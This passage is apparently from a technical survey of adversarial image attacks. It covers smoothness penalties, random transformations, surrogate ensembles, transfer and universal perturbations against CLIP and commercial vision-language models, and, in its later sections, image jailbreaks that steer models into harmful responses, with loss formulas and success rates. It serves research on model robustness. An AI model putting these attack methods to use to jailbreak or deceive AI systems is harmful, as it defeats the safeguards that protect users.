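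In Woo and Lee's sweep, by contrast, adding TV more than doubled the reduction in objectness. Both sweeps were digital and used random transformations at every TV weight, so neither printing nor a lack of EOT explains the difference.

Woo and Lee don't say how many pictures they used to build their patches. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, describe a similar street scene and the same patch sizes and form of loss. They built their street patches from 780 pictures and tested them on 63 others.

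| | Woo and Lee | Yuan and Zhang |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Hide cars from a detector | Get a chosen label from a classifier |
| Pictures behind each patch | Probably hundreds, going by the earlier study | One anchor view |
| Random transformations | Scale, rotation, brightness, contrast, weather | Scale, rotation, perspective, cropping, colour, blur, compression, lower resolution |
| Change between test views | Different pictures from about the same height | Camera angle, distance and framing |
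| Measure | Average reduction in objectness | ASR |

Neither study varies these differences one at a time, so any explanation is an inference.

The transformations probably explain part of why TV brought only small gains. Yuan and Zhang's default EOT blurs and compresses the image and can shrink it to 60% of its size. These steps often remove fine detail, so the optimiser gains less from adding it, even when the TV weight is zero. Full EOT also worked over a wider range of distances than geometric changes alone, and some of TV's small gains were in distance too. This is consistent with blur and TV having partly the same effect.

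The aerial training did include some blur, though. Woo and Lee's rain and fog settings blur the picture, and resizing it before detection also mixes pixels. If one of their strips, 400 by 25 pixels in the original file, ends up 40 pixels long, each pixel of the final picture mixes about 100 pixels of the patch. The gradient then carries almost no information about any single patch pixel, so TV has to do the smoothing. Yuan and Zhang's objects fill much more of the frame. Yuan and Zhang also start each optimisation three times from different random patterns, so a failed search is less likely to spoil the result.

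TV is also more useful and less risky for hiding an object than for producing a chosen label. Broad areas of colour may make a detector miss a car, and even Woo and Lee's nearly plain strips reduced objectness by 47%. A chosen label probably needs more specific features, which heavy smoothing could remove.

The different measures could widen the gap further. Objectness reduction includes every partial drop in the detector's score, while ASR changes only when the classifier switches to or from the chosen label, so a penalty that strengthens a patch a little in every view could leave ASR almost unchanged. In many of Yuan and Zhang's views, the patch is also too small or too oblique to work, and smoothing can't make it more visible.

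Based on the number of training pictures alone, we would expect the opposite result. A patch built from one picture should overfit more easily than a patch built from hundreds, so TV should help it more. EOT's random versions of the one picture may make up for the missing pictures, at least when the test stays in the same scene.

The TV weights are also hard to compare, although both studies use 2.5 as their default. The aerial attack lowers an objectness score, which can't fall by more than 1, so the TV penalty soon outweighs it. Yuan and Zhang use a margin loss, based on the gap between the classifier's score for the chosen label and its highest score for any other label. That gap can be much larger than 1, which may be why a weight of 5 did no visible harm in their test, while the aerial attack was already getting weaker at 4.

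The effect of a total variation (TV) penalty can depend on the model, even within one study. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares a patch with and without a TV term on three detectors, using a score that falls as the attack gets stronger. Removing TV weakened the attack on Faster R-CNN, raising the score from 29.27 to 37.81. The score rose only from 23.61 to 25.04 on YOLOv5 and barely changed on SSD.

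Repeating Yuan and Zhang's TV sweep with only geometric transformations would directly test whether blur and lower resolution had been substituting for TV. If they had, the patch without TV should fall much further behind those with it.

### Light, movement and other tasks

AdvScene covers only flat, printed patches that don't change once attached, in scenes where little else moves, so it leaves out objects whose whole surface is part of the attack, such as the turtle. An attacker could also optimise a pattern directly on a 3D reconstruction, as *3D Gaussian Splatting Driven Multi-View Robust Physical Adversarial Camouflage Generation* (Lou, Jia and colleagues, 2025) does. The ranking of constraints for patches built from one view may not apply to such a pattern, because it is optimised over many real viewpoints.

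Yuan and Zhang also leave out changes in lighting, shadows, weather, motion blur and reflections. Lighting is the most important omission. *REAP* (2022), a benchmark that draws patches onto 14,651 images of real road signs, found that the lighting adjustment and the patch's position affected attack success most. Yuan and Zhang's default EOT does vary brightness and colour, but they didn't test those changes separately. Their finding that geometric transformations matter most therefore applies to a moving camera under fairly constant light.

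They compared the constraints only for attacks that must produce a chosen label, which worked over the narrowest range of views of the three tasks. Hiding an object worked over a wider range in the same scenes, and Woo and Lee found a large benefit from TV for that task. Comparing TV weights for hiding attacks in rebuilt scenes would show whether smoothness can widen the range of views when the attack doesn't have to produce a particular label.

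## Random resizing, cropping and many surrogates as routes to unseen models

Yuan and Zhang's random transformations helped because they resembled the camera movements in the test. When an attacker wants to fool an unseen model, that model may receive the pattern at the same size, angle and position as the surrogate did. Random transformations can still help in this case, but for a less direct reason.

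### What two models have in common

A linear example shows the idea. Suppose the surrogate's response to a pattern v is w_A · v and an unseen model's response is w_B · v, with

$$w_A = s + a, \qquad w_B = s + b$$

Both models respond to the vector s, while only the surrogate responds to a and only the unseen model responds to b. Suppose the three vectors are perpendicular, s has length 1, and a and b each have length 3. Among patterns of length 1, the one along w_A produces the largest response on the surrogate, √10 (about 3.16), but only 1/√10 (about 0.32) on the unseen model. A pattern of length 1 along s produces a response of 1 on both. Using s instead of w_A therefore reduces the response on the surrogate by about two thirds and roughly triples it on the unseen model.

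However, the surrogate's gradient gives w_A, not s. Random transformations can separate s from a if a depends on exactly how the pattern lines up with the pixel grid. The checkerboard in the first section became its own negative after a shift of one pixel, so its average response was zero, while the edge kept most of its response. If a resembles the checkerboard and s resembles the edge, the average gradient over random shifts points roughly along s.

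The argument fails where a model-specific part survives the transformations. A network might respond strongly to some broad texture that other networks ignore, and shifting the picture won't remove that. More surrogates can. If M surrogates share s and their specific parts are all perpendicular, averaging shrinks the specific part to 3/√M, and the best pattern for the average produces a response on a new model of

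$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 9/M}}$$

This is 0.32 for one surrogate, 0.80 for 16 and 0.94 for 64, so the first few surrogates help most.

### Random resizing and padding

In *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2019) added random transformations to the basic iterative method. At each step, with probability p, they resize the current image to a random size and surround it with black pixels, at a random position, to reach a fixed size. Otherwise they leave it alone. For networks that take pictures 299 pixels wide, the resized image is 299 to 329 pixels wide and the padded one 330. The update is

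$$x_{n+1} = \mathrm{Clip}\left(x_n + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(T(x_n; p), y)\right)\right)$$

Here α is the step size, T is the random transformation, J is the loss for the correct label y, and Clip enforces the max-norm limit. With p = 0 this is the basic iterative method. With p = 1 it is close to expectation over transformation (EOT) with a single random draw per step. Values in between roughly maximise a mixture of two losses:

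$$(1-p)\,J(x,y) + p\,\mathbb{E}_t\left[J(t(x),y)\right]$$

Xie and colleagues varied p in attacks that used several surrogates at once. As p rose, the attacks succeeded more often on networks outside the set and less often on the surrogates, as expected from the linear example. Even a small p raised success considerably on the other networks and lowered it only slightly on the surrogates. Xie and colleagues suggest p = 1 against a network unlike any the attacker has, and a moderate value if the attack must also work on familiar ones.

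The transformations are mild, enlarging the picture by at most a tenth, and nobody expects the unseen network to receive a padded picture. The gain therefore supports the idea that the basic method relies on detail tied to one pixel grid.

### One smoothed gradient instead of many shifts

Averaging over shifts takes a lot of computation if the attacker evaluates every shift separately. With shifts of up to 7 pixels in each direction, there are 15 × 15 = 225 positions, and each needs its own pass through the network. In *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019) replaced the 225 passes with one.

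Let T_ij shift a picture by i and j pixels, and let w_ij be the weight of that shift. The exact gradient of the weighted loss takes the network's gradient at each shifted picture, moves it back to the original position, and adds up the results. Dong and colleagues assume that a small shift hardly changes the network's gradient, so they use the gradient at the unshifted picture every time:

$$\nabla_x \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,J(T_{ij}(x), y) \;\approx\; \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,T_{-i,-j}\left(\nabla_x J(x,y)\right) = W * \nabla_x J(x,y)$$

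The sum of shifted copies of one gradient is a blurred gradient. The attacker therefore computes the gradient once and blurs it with the kernel W, a small grid of weights.

We can show the effect with one row of pixels and a kernel with weights ¼, ½ and ¼, assuming the patterns continue beyond the row.

| Gradient before smoothing | Gradient after smoothing |
|---|---|
| +1, −1, +1, −1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
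| −1, −1, +1, +1 | −1, −½, +½, +1 |

The kernel cancels out the alternating gradient. The gradient with one edge keeps its signs, and because the attack then uses only the signs, the edge in the image stays as sharp as before. A total variation (TV) penalty acts on the finished pattern, whereas the kernel keeps fine detail from building up during the search.

Dong and colleagues justify the shortcut by noting that convolutional networks respond in nearly the same way when a picture moves slightly. This justification is weaker than it looks, because if shifting the picture didn't change a network's loss at all, the gradient would shift with it. Moving each gradient back would then give 225 identical copies, whose average would need no blurring. It is safer to treat the kernel as a smoothness constraint on the gradient and judge it by its results.

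The method of Dong and colleagues fooled unseen networks more often as the kernel grew to about 15 by 15 pixels, after which the success rate levelled off. Combined with other techniques, including random resizing, it fooled eight defended networks 82% of the time on average. Like Xie and colleagues, they made a separate perturbation for each picture.

### Limits on the scale of texture

An attacker can also limit the scale of the pattern's texture directly with a wavelet transform, which splits an image into a coarse version and the details lost at each of several scales. The simplest kind, the Haar transform, works on blocks of 2 by 2 pixels. For each block it stores the average and three differences: left against right, top against bottom, and one diagonal against the other. It then treats the averages as a smaller image and repeats the process for larger scales.

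To remove the finest texture, the attacker sets the three finest differences to zero after each optimisation step, which gives all four pixels in a block their average value. Like the camera that mixes 2 by 2 blocks, this turns the 4 by 4 checkerboard plain grey and leaves the image that has one edge unchanged. If the edge is one column further right, it cuts through the blocks, and the last two columns become grey. A transform with overlapping blocks reduces this dependence on position.

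Averaging can't push a pixel beyond the max-norm limit, so the two constraints are easy to combine.

A wavelet limit differs from TV mainly in letting the attacker set a separate limit for each scale, including the coarse ones. It could, for example, remove single-pixel noise but keep the thin bands of the strongest Perlin patterns, which TV would penalise. Whether this helps on unseen models depends on whether they respond to the same scales as the surrogate. An attacker could check this by removing one scale at a time.

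### Random crops against commercial models

By 2025, the hardest black-box targets were commercial vision-language models (VLMs). In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) attacked several of them with random cropping, trying to make each model describe a photograph as if it were another picture, the target image.

The surrogates were three versions of CLIP, which consists of an image encoder and a text encoder trained together on pictures and their captions. Each encoder turns its input into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a picture's embedding lies close to that of a fitting caption. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction.

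At each of 300 steps, the attack takes a random crop of the perturbed photograph, enlarges it to full size, and adjusts the perturbation to bring the crop's embedding closer to that of the target image or a crop of it. If x is the photograph, x* the target image, δ the perturbation, and f₁ to f₃ the image encoders, the attack solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{t,t'}\left[\frac{1}{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3}\cos\left(f_j(t(x+\delta)),\, f_j(t'(x^*))\right)\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le 16$$

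The perturbation δ is specific to one photograph and one target image. The attack therefore transfers across models but isn't universal across pictures.

Li and colleagues first examined failed attacks, whose perturbations had pixel values spread almost evenly over the permitted range, with little visible structure. Depending on the attack and the VLM, 6% to 76% of the failed attempts produced vague descriptions with words such as "blurry" or "abstract". In these cases, the perturbation had disrupted the model's recognition of the original image without making it recognise anything else.

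Versions of the attack without cropping, which compared the whole photograph with the whole target image, reached the highest similarity on the surrogates but the lowest attack success rate (ASR) on the commercial models. This is unusually direct evidence of overfitting. Cropping the photograph was essential, while cropping the target image made only a marginal difference. Rotations and shifts, which also leave part of the photograph out of view, worked fairly well, but random colour changes did not.

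The size of the crops matters too. The table gives the ASR for crops that cover different shares of the photograph's area.

| Share of the area | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 40% | 57% | 63% | 0% |
| 10% to 90% | 90% | 81% | 12% |
| 50% to 90% | 95% | 85% | 22% |
| 50% to 100% | 95% | 78% | 26% |

Li and colleagues want successive crops to overlap, so that the steps build on each other, but also to differ, so that each adds detail. Two crops that each cover more than half of the picture must overlap, while two that each cover a tenth may not. Large crops also concentrate the perturbation in the middle. A square crop with half the picture's area is about 71% as wide as the picture, so it always contains the central 41% of the width and height. Pixels there get a gradient at every step, while pixels in the corners get one only occasionally.

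They also sketch a proof that matching parts of two images can bring their embeddings closer than matching the whole images. But this doesn't explain the transfer, because the whole-image version achieved closer embeddings on the surrogates and still transferred worst.

In the main test, with 100 photographs, the attack success rate (ASR) was 95% on GPT-4o, 78% on Gemini 2.0 and 29% on Claude 3.5. The reasoning models of the time, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, were no more resistant, with an ASR of 94% on o1. All these models are now several generations old.

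Loose matches can also count as successes. Li and colleagues had the same VLM describe the attacked photograph and the target image, and a language model scored the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. Any score above 0.3 counted as a success, although on their scale 0.3 to 0.5 means "related but not highly similar". In a larger test with 1,000 photographs, the ASR on GPT-4o was 86.8% at a threshold of 0.3, 39.9% at 0.7 and 5.6% at 0.9. The attack usually changed the subject of the description, but the new description rarely matched the target's in detail.

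The choice of surrogates mattered as well as the crops, and each commercial model depended on different ones.

| Surrogates | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 95% | 78% | 26% |
| Without ViT-g/14 | 66% | 39% | 17% |
| Without ViT-B/16 | 85% | 76% | 17% |
| Without ViT-B/32 | 91% | 81% | 3% |

These encoders divide a picture into square patches, and the last number in each name gives the patch width in pixels. Li and colleagues observe that the encoders with small patches produce fine detail in the perturbation, while ViT-B/32 produces larger structure. If that explains the table, Claude 3.5 responded mainly to coarse structure, and the best texture scale for an attack differs between commercial models. But the encoders also differ in size and training data, so patch width is only one possible explanation.

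### Up to 64 encoders and one perturbation

CLIP is also a natural surrogate for universal perturbations, because many VLMs contain its image encoder. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, built single perturbations that each work across pictures, datasets, encoders and tasks. Their algorithm relies on a large pool of surrogates and contains no random transformations.

The perturbation δ has to push every picture's embedding away from where it was. For a set of k image encoders and pictures x from a training set, the attack solves

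$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\cos\left(f_i(x+\delta),\, f_i(x)\right)\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \frac{12}{255}$$

With 64 encoders, computing every gradient at every step would be slow. X-Transfer therefore picks a few at each step, and treats the choice as a bandit problem, named after a gambler who must decide which of several slot machines to play. It scores encoder i as

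$$R_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_i}}$$

R_i is a running average of the loss on encoder i, which is high while the perturbation fails to fool that encoder. In the second term, n_i is the number of times the attack has picked encoder i, and n is the total number of picks. This term is large for encoders that the attack has rarely picked. The attack therefore concentrates on encoders it hasn't yet fooled, but still picks the others.

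Huang and colleagues tested the perturbations on nine other CLIP encoders and eight image datasets. They define attack success rate (ASR) as the relative fall in the model's score, so a drop in accuracy from 80% to 20% counts as 75%.

| Encoders in the pool | Picked at each step | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 48.4% |
| 16 | 4 | 69.2% |
| 32 | 8 | 73.6% |
| 64 | 16 | 75.6% |

The best earlier universal perturbation reached 51.6%. The gains shrink as the pool grows, as in the linear example. However, the larger pools also contain larger encoders, so the number of surrogates isn't the only thing that changes.

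Selecting the encoders carefully contributes little. When the attack picked encoders from the pool of 16 at random, the ASR was still 66.9%, so about nine tenths of the gain over a single encoder came from having a varied pool. Huang and colleagues call random selection "significantly poorer" and credit their reward score with the attack's success, but a difference of 2.3 points doesn't support this. The more useful finding is that picking just one encoder per step worked about as well as using all 16 and took 0.3 GPU-days instead of 8.

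A pool of surrogates helps only with a suitable loss. Combining the same selection method with the loss from ETU, an earlier attack on CLIP, gave an average ASR of 48.2%, slightly below the 49.8% of ETU with one encoder. Changing the training pictures from ImageNet to MSCOCO lowered the ASR by only 3.8 points. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that unrelated training pictures worked about equally well.

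The tested encoders are unseen, but some are closely related to the surrogates. One is a ViT-H/14 trained with CLIPA on DataComp, and every pool of 16 or more surrogates contains a smaller encoder trained with the same method on the same data. The results show that a perturbation can transfer between models in the CLIP family, but they don't establish that it can transfer to any vision model.

VLMs are a more distant target because they generate text. In a captioning test on MSCOCO, the perturbation from the largest pool lowered BLIP-2's score by 64.1%, compared with 18.9% for the single-encoder version. On LLaVA, the drops were 29.6% and 9.4%. MiniGPT-4 has the same kind of image encoder as BLIP-2, but its captioning score fell by only 28.6%, so the processing after the encoder also matters. On VizWiz questions, the largest pool lowered MiniGPT-4's score by 4.0%, less than several older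 perturbations did.

Surprisingly, the perturbations resemble buildings mixed with fragments of nonsense text, even though no term in the loss encourages visible structure. When the attack used more encoders together, these shapes became clearer and the ASR rose. This fits the idea that patterns which affect many models are coarser and more regular than those tuned to one. Transformations and smoothness penalties also push perturbations in that direction. However, CLIP encoders associated some of the building-like patterns with cheese, so the encoders' associations differ from what people see.

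Huang and colleagues do use a TV penalty in a patch version of the attack. There the optimiser chooses both the pattern Δ and a mask m that determines where it covers the picture, and the loss includes

$$\alpha\|m\|_1 + \beta\left(\mathrm{TV}(m) + \mathrm{TV}(\Delta)\right)$$

The first term keeps the patch small and the second keeps its shape and pattern smooth. The average ASR was 49.9% with 16 encoders, 55.9% with 32 and 96.0% with 64. The last jump is hard to interpret because the size weight α also fell, from 0.00003 to 0.00002 to 0.00001, which allows a larger patch. No test left out TV, so the effect of TV is unknown.

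### One encoder and a list of words

*One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) presents UnivIntruder, an attack that uses a single CLIP model instead of many surrogates, and no pictures from the target model's training dataset. The attacker supplies the label they want, such as "hen", and the names of the other labels the target model can give. The attack then produces one perturbation that should make many different models label any picture "hen".

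The loss has two unusual features. The first is that it uses changes in embeddings instead of the embeddings themselves. Let x̂ be the perturbed and transformed version of picture x, E_I the image encoder and E_T the text encoder. With y the label of the original picture and c any other label, the attack computes

$$D_x = E_I(\hat{x}) - E_I(x), \qquad D_c = E_T(c) - E_T(y)$$

If all the training pictures have a blue tint, a perturbation optimised on plain embeddings may end up compensating for the blue. The tint roughly cancels in the difference D_x if it adds about the same amount to both embeddings.

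The second feature is the list of competing labels. For the target label c* and M competing labels, the loss is

$$L = -\log\frac{e^{\cos(D_x, D_{c^*})}}{e^{\cos(D_x, D_{c^*})} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{\cos(D_x, D_{c_i})}}$$

A perturbation that moves pictures towards "hen" may also move them towards "rooster" or "partridge". A classifier with all three labels outputs only one, so "hen" must score higher than the other two.

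Before passing each picture to CLIP, the attack rotates it by up to 5 degrees, shifts and rescales it by up to 5% each, flips it left to right half the time, and blanks out three random rectangles. The test pictures don't get any of these changes.

With a max-norm limit of 32/255, UnivIntruder's perturbation made seven families of ImageNet classifiers label an average of 69.7% of pictures as hens. Older attacks averaged only 9.4% to 28.2% when Xu and colleagues gave them the same CLIP model as a surrogate. One of them, CGNC, reached 66.9% with a surrogate trained on ImageNet itself, so UnivIntruder's main advantage is that it needs no such surrogate.

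Xu and colleagues removed the main components one at a time. The table gives the ASR on ImageNet.

| Version | ResNet | VGG | MobileNet | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete attack | 77.60% | 65.82% | 85.15% | 63.45% |
| Without random transformations | 2.43% | 0.42% | 11.52% | 6.45% |
| Without competing labels | 20.41% | 16.30% | 25.02% | 13.57% |
| With plain embeddings | 66.83% | 45.05% | 70.74% | 48.73% |

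Removing the transformations reduced the attack's success the most in every column of their table, although the caption describes the loss's two features as particularly crucial. The same is true of their results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where success without transformations was higher but still far below that of the complete attack. This is the clearest evidence so far that transformations can make a universal perturbation work on unseen models, but it doesn't show which transformations matter. Rotating by 5 degrees is a mild change, while blanking out rectangles and flipping the picture are larger ones. Xu and colleagues intended the rectangles to stop the perturbation from depending on any one region, much as random crops do.

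The average also depended on the surrogate and the label. Replacing CLIP with SigLIP, a related model, lowered it from 69.7% to 51.5%, and replacing CLIP with ImageBind lowered it to 65.0%. Averages for "jeans", "sombrero" and "amphibious vehicle" were between 64% and 70%, but the average for "labrador retriever" was only 23.0%. This may be partly because ImageNet has many similar labels for other dog breeds, though Xu and colleagues suggest that some labels depend on colours or coarse features that a perturbation can't easily reproduce.

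Size was another large cost of generality. At 16/255, the limit Li and colleagues used, the average on ImageNet classifiers fell to 30.4%.

The same smaller perturbation did better on commercial VLMs, with an ASR of 80% on Claude 3.5, 64% on GPT-4 and 54% on GPT-4o. The measure is looser here, because an answer that mentions both the original object and a hen counts as a success. Only 52%, 34% and 16% of answers, respectively, named the hen alone. For a further 24% of pictures, GPT-4o described the hen as an unnatural transparent layer over the scene, which counts as a failure. Every test used the same request to classify the picture, so the results don't measure universality across prompts.

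Li and colleagues found the reverse order for these models, with their attack doing far better on GPT-4o than on Claude 3.5. The goals and measures differ, but the choice of surrogates may help explain the reversal. UnivIntruder's only surrogate is a ViT-B/32, and Li and colleagues lost nearly all their success on Claude 3.5 when they removed that type of model.

### Transformations, surrogates or loss?

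In the ablations, X-Transfer does well without any transformations, but UnivIntruder fails on ImageNet without them. The linear example may explain the difference. UnivIntruder has one surrogate, so only the transformations can remove what is specific to that model. X-Transfer averages over many encoders, which already removes much of what is specific to each one.

The goals also differ, since UnivIntruder has to make the model give every picture one particular label out of a thousand, whereas the main X-Transfer perturbations only have to make the model wrong. A perturbation that relies on one network's quirks may still disturb another network, as Zhang and colleagues' "sea lion" perturbation did, but it is unlikely to produce the chosen label there.

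Li and colleagues used both crops and several surrogates, and found that removing either made the attack much less successful. They report that combining the two improves the attack by more than the sum of their separate gains. This is possible even if both remove the same kind of overfitting, because success depends on a threshold, and two changes that each move the model partway to the target can be enough to cross it only when combined.

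In both universal attacks, how much the other components help also depends on the loss. X-Transfer gained nothing from using 16 encoders with ETU's loss, and UnivIntruder lost about three quarters of its success on ImageNet without the competing labels, even with all its transformations. Testing one and 16 encoders, each with and without transformations, under the same loss and target would show how far surrogates and transformations can replace each other.

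## One image for many prompts in vision-language models

The tests on commercial vision-language models (VLMs) described so far used only one kind of request for each attack. Users can ask a VLM anything about a picture, and a pattern made for one question may fail on another.

### Ten prompts instead of one

Luo, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies*, asked whether one adversarial image could mislead a VLM whatever the user asks. They call this property cross-prompt transferability, although it is universality across prompts.

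They perturbed ordinary photographs, with a max-norm limit of 16/255, to make the model give one fixed short answer to every prompt. An attempt succeeded only if the output matched that answer exactly. The prompts were general questions that could be asked about any picture, questions about the particular picture, requests for a one-word label, and requests for a caption. They tested three open models, OpenFlamingo-9B, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP.

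The simplest attack minimises the loss on a single prompt, and a second version adds up the loss over several prompts. Luo and colleagues' own method, the Cross-Prompt Attack (CroPA), also changes the prompts during optimisation. A VLM turns each piece of a prompt into an embedding, and CroPA adds a perturbation δ_q to these embeddings that makes the attack as hard as possible. For a photograph x, prompt q and target answer T, it looks for the image perturbation δ that solves

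$$\min_{\delta}\,\max_{\delta_q}\; L\left(f(x+\delta,\, q+\delta_q),\, T\right)$$

CroPA alternates between updating the image to lower the loss and updating the prompts to raise it. At test time, the prompts are ordinary text again. Wang and colleagues' min-max attack also trains against the hardest cases, but it only reweights a fixed list of cases, while CroPA creates new ones.

The table gives the ASR on new prompts, averaged over the four kinds.

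| Prompts used to build the image | OpenFlamingo, plain sum | OpenFlamingo, CroPA | BLIP-2, plain sum | BLIP-2, CroPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 44% | 34% | 60% |
| 5 | 56% | 70% | 58% | 82% |
| 10 | 62% | 74% | 71% | 86% |
| 50 | 57% | 75% | 70% | 90% |
| 100 | 60% | 77% | 69% | 92% |

The plain sum's success more than doubles on both models when the number of prompts rises from one to ten, but doesn't improve from ten to 100. Luo and colleagues explain this with a two-dimensional plot in which the altered embeddings hardly overlap with those of the original prompts, although the real word closest to each altered embedding is still the original one. CroPA therefore trains the image on prompts that nobody could type, and adding more typed prompts doesn't reach the same embeddings. The plot is only suggestive because it compresses thousands of dimensions into two, but the numbers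 in the table fit the explanation.

Success depended on both the kind of prompt and the model. With ten prompts, CroPA's images made OpenFlamingo give the fixed answer to 98% of picture-specific questions but only 34% of caption requests. A short fixed phrase is a more natural answer to a question than to a caption request. On BLIP-2, however, the attack succeeded on 84% of caption requests.

On OpenFlamingo, raising the perturbation limit from 8/255 to 16/255 increased CroPA's success rate from 45% to 74%, but raising it to 32/255 increased the rate only to 75%. Randomly rotating the images reduced the rate only from 74% to 70%, although Luo and colleagues used no random transformations to build them.

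None of this made the images general in other respects. The ASR was close to zero when both the photograph and the prompt were new, and also on models with a very different design. Images built on BLIP-2 succeeded 8% of the time on InstructBLIP, a closely related model with a different language model, and images built on InstructBLIP succeeded 6% of the time on BLIP-2.

### A replication, and an attempt to cover new photographs

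In *Revisiting CroPA*, Mittal, Pandey and colleagues (2025) repeated these experiments with the published code. For the same target answer on OpenFlamingo, they measured an ASR of 29% with one prompt, 61% with ten and 77% with CroPA, compared with 22%, 62% and 74% in the original. CroPA also had the highest overall ASR for the other five target answers they tried. However, success on a single kind of prompt could rise and fall during optimisation, even while the overall ASR increased.

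They also built a single perturbation for many photographs and tested it on new ones. Any change from the correct answer counted as a success, which is much easier to achieve than forcing one exact answer. The success rate was 44% without mixing the training photographs. It rose to 71% with SCMix, which averages two random crops of a photograph and blends in a little of another photograph, and to 56% with CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one photograph into another.

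Both methods change the photographs under the perturbation, whereas expectation over transformation (EOT) changes the pattern itself, so they are more like adding training pictures than rotating a patch. I would not rely on the size of the gain, because each figure is the best from the whole run, and the rates for labels and captions are all multiples of 5%, which suggests a small test. But the overfitting account does predict a gain.

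The starting point of the optimisation also affects how often the attack succeeds. Mittal and colleagues generated a picture that matched the target answer, then started the optimisation from a perturbation that made the model's image encoder represent the photograph similarly to that picture. On BLIP-2 this raised CroPA's average ASR from 80% to 92%, with most of the gain on captions. The goal and the limits on δ were the same, so better images had been available that the search missed from its usual starting point.

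### Jailbreak images that work on one model

An image that always produces the same answer can work by making the model ignore the question, but a jailbreak image must leave the model able to process each harmful request and give a useful response to it.

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2025) looked for such images using more than 40 open VLMs, 18 of which they built themselves. Most of the VLMs came from Prismatic, a family that combines a few image encoders and language models in many ways, so they could change one component at a time. They optimised whole images, rather than faint perturbations, to make harmful responses more likely across a set of harmful requests. Claude 3 Opus then rated how harmful and useful the responses were.

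The first images were each optimised against one of 30 VLMs. Every image jailbroke the model it was built on, usually within 500 optimisation steps, and safety training of the language model made no difference to the speed. Each image was also universal across requests to that model. The images had little or no effect on other VLMs, even those that shared an image encoder or a language model with the original.

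Building one image on eight VLMs at once didn't make it transfer to other models either. Schaeffer and colleagues tried three such groups, and each group's image jailbroke all eight of its models on new requests but none outside the group. Surprisingly, jailbreaking all eight models took about as many steps as jailbreaking one. A larger pool of surrogates did help X-Transfer, but that attack only has to disturb an encoder's output, while a jailbreak has to steer the language model that comes after it.

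### When the images did transfer

Schaeffer and colleagues then made transfer as easy as they could. Their VLMs shared an image encoder, a language model and the starting values of the connector, the small network that passes the encoder's output to the language model. The VLMs differed only in how training continued from there.

The image partly worked when the second model had seen extra training data. It raised the rating of the responses from about 15% without the attack to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the model used to build the image. Longer training on the same data gradually removed the effect. An image built on a model after one pass through the data scored only about 40% on the same model after three passes, compared with about 30% without an attack.

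Some VLMs train the connector and the language model together in one stage, while others first train the connector alone and then both. This small difference in training was enough to stop transfer. An image built on a one-stage model had no effect on the two-stage version of the same model. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the extra stage amounts to starting the connector from different values. They conclude that the way visual information enters the language model is critical for transfer. This would also explain why an image can fail to transfer between models that share an encoder.

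Groups of very similar models were the exception. When the attack used eight close relatives of the target, the image came close to the maximum score on it, and using eight worked better than using one or two. The two-stage model still resisted the attack. An attacker would rarely have eight near-copies of a commercial model, so this result is more useful for understanding transfer than for judging the threat.

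### Too much freedom?

Schaeffer and colleagues offer one possible reason for the failures, which is that an image gives the optimiser too much freedom. Earlier text jailbreaks, which did transfer to commercial models, consisted of about 20 word pieces from a vocabulary of at most 160,000. That allows roughly 10¹⁰⁰ combinations. An image of 512 by 512 pixels with three colour channels allows

$$256^{512\times 512\times 3} \approx 10^{2{,}000{,}000}$$

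With so many candidate images, the optimiser can easily find one that works on eight models and no others. The researchers suggest that adding models is unlikely to constrain the image enough, so reliable transfer may need constraints, regularisation or a better optimisation method.

The number of possible patterns alone can't be the explanation. The 2017 universal perturbations had 150,528 pixel values, each of which could change by up to 10 in either direction, allowing about 10^199,000 patterns. They still transferred to unseen classifiers, though they had an easier goal because any wrong label was enough. Transfer seems to depend on what share of the patterns that work on the surrogate also work on other models, and that share may be much smaller for jailbreaks. In that case, a constraint helps only if it removes mostly patterns that are specific to one model.

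Schaeffer and colleagues are careful not to rule out transferable image jailbreaks, and say they lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated attacks.

### Constraints on the image and a looser loss

Cui and colleagues presented such an attack, UltraBreak, at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. They trained a single image on one surrogate, the open model Qwen2-VL-7B, and tested it on other VLMs with requests that weren't used to train the image. UltraBreak combines three constraints on the image with a less demanding loss.

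Two of the constraints are familiar, namely random changes of angle, size and position on a blank background, and a total variation (TV) penalty. The third is a limit on the range of pixel values, which Cui and colleagues write as

$$x' = \mathrm{clip}(\gamma x + \beta,\; 0,\; 1)$$

The fixed numbers γ and β scale and shift every value. For example, with γ = 0.5 and β = 0.25, black would become dark grey and white would become light grey. This prevents the optimiser from relying on extreme values. Unlike a max-norm limit, it doesn't require the image to stay close to any photograph.

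These constraints make the search harder. The usual loss for a jailbreak adds to the difficulty, since it asks for one exact sequence of words, although many other responses would serve the attacker equally well. Cui and colleagues therefore compare meanings. A language model stores an embedding for every word piece in its vocabulary, and pieces with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings. If p_v is the probability the model gives to piece v as its next output and e_v is the embedding of that piece, the expected embedding is

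$$\mu = \sum_v p_v\, e_v$$

The loss for that position is 1 − cos(μ, e), where e is the embedding the attacker wants.

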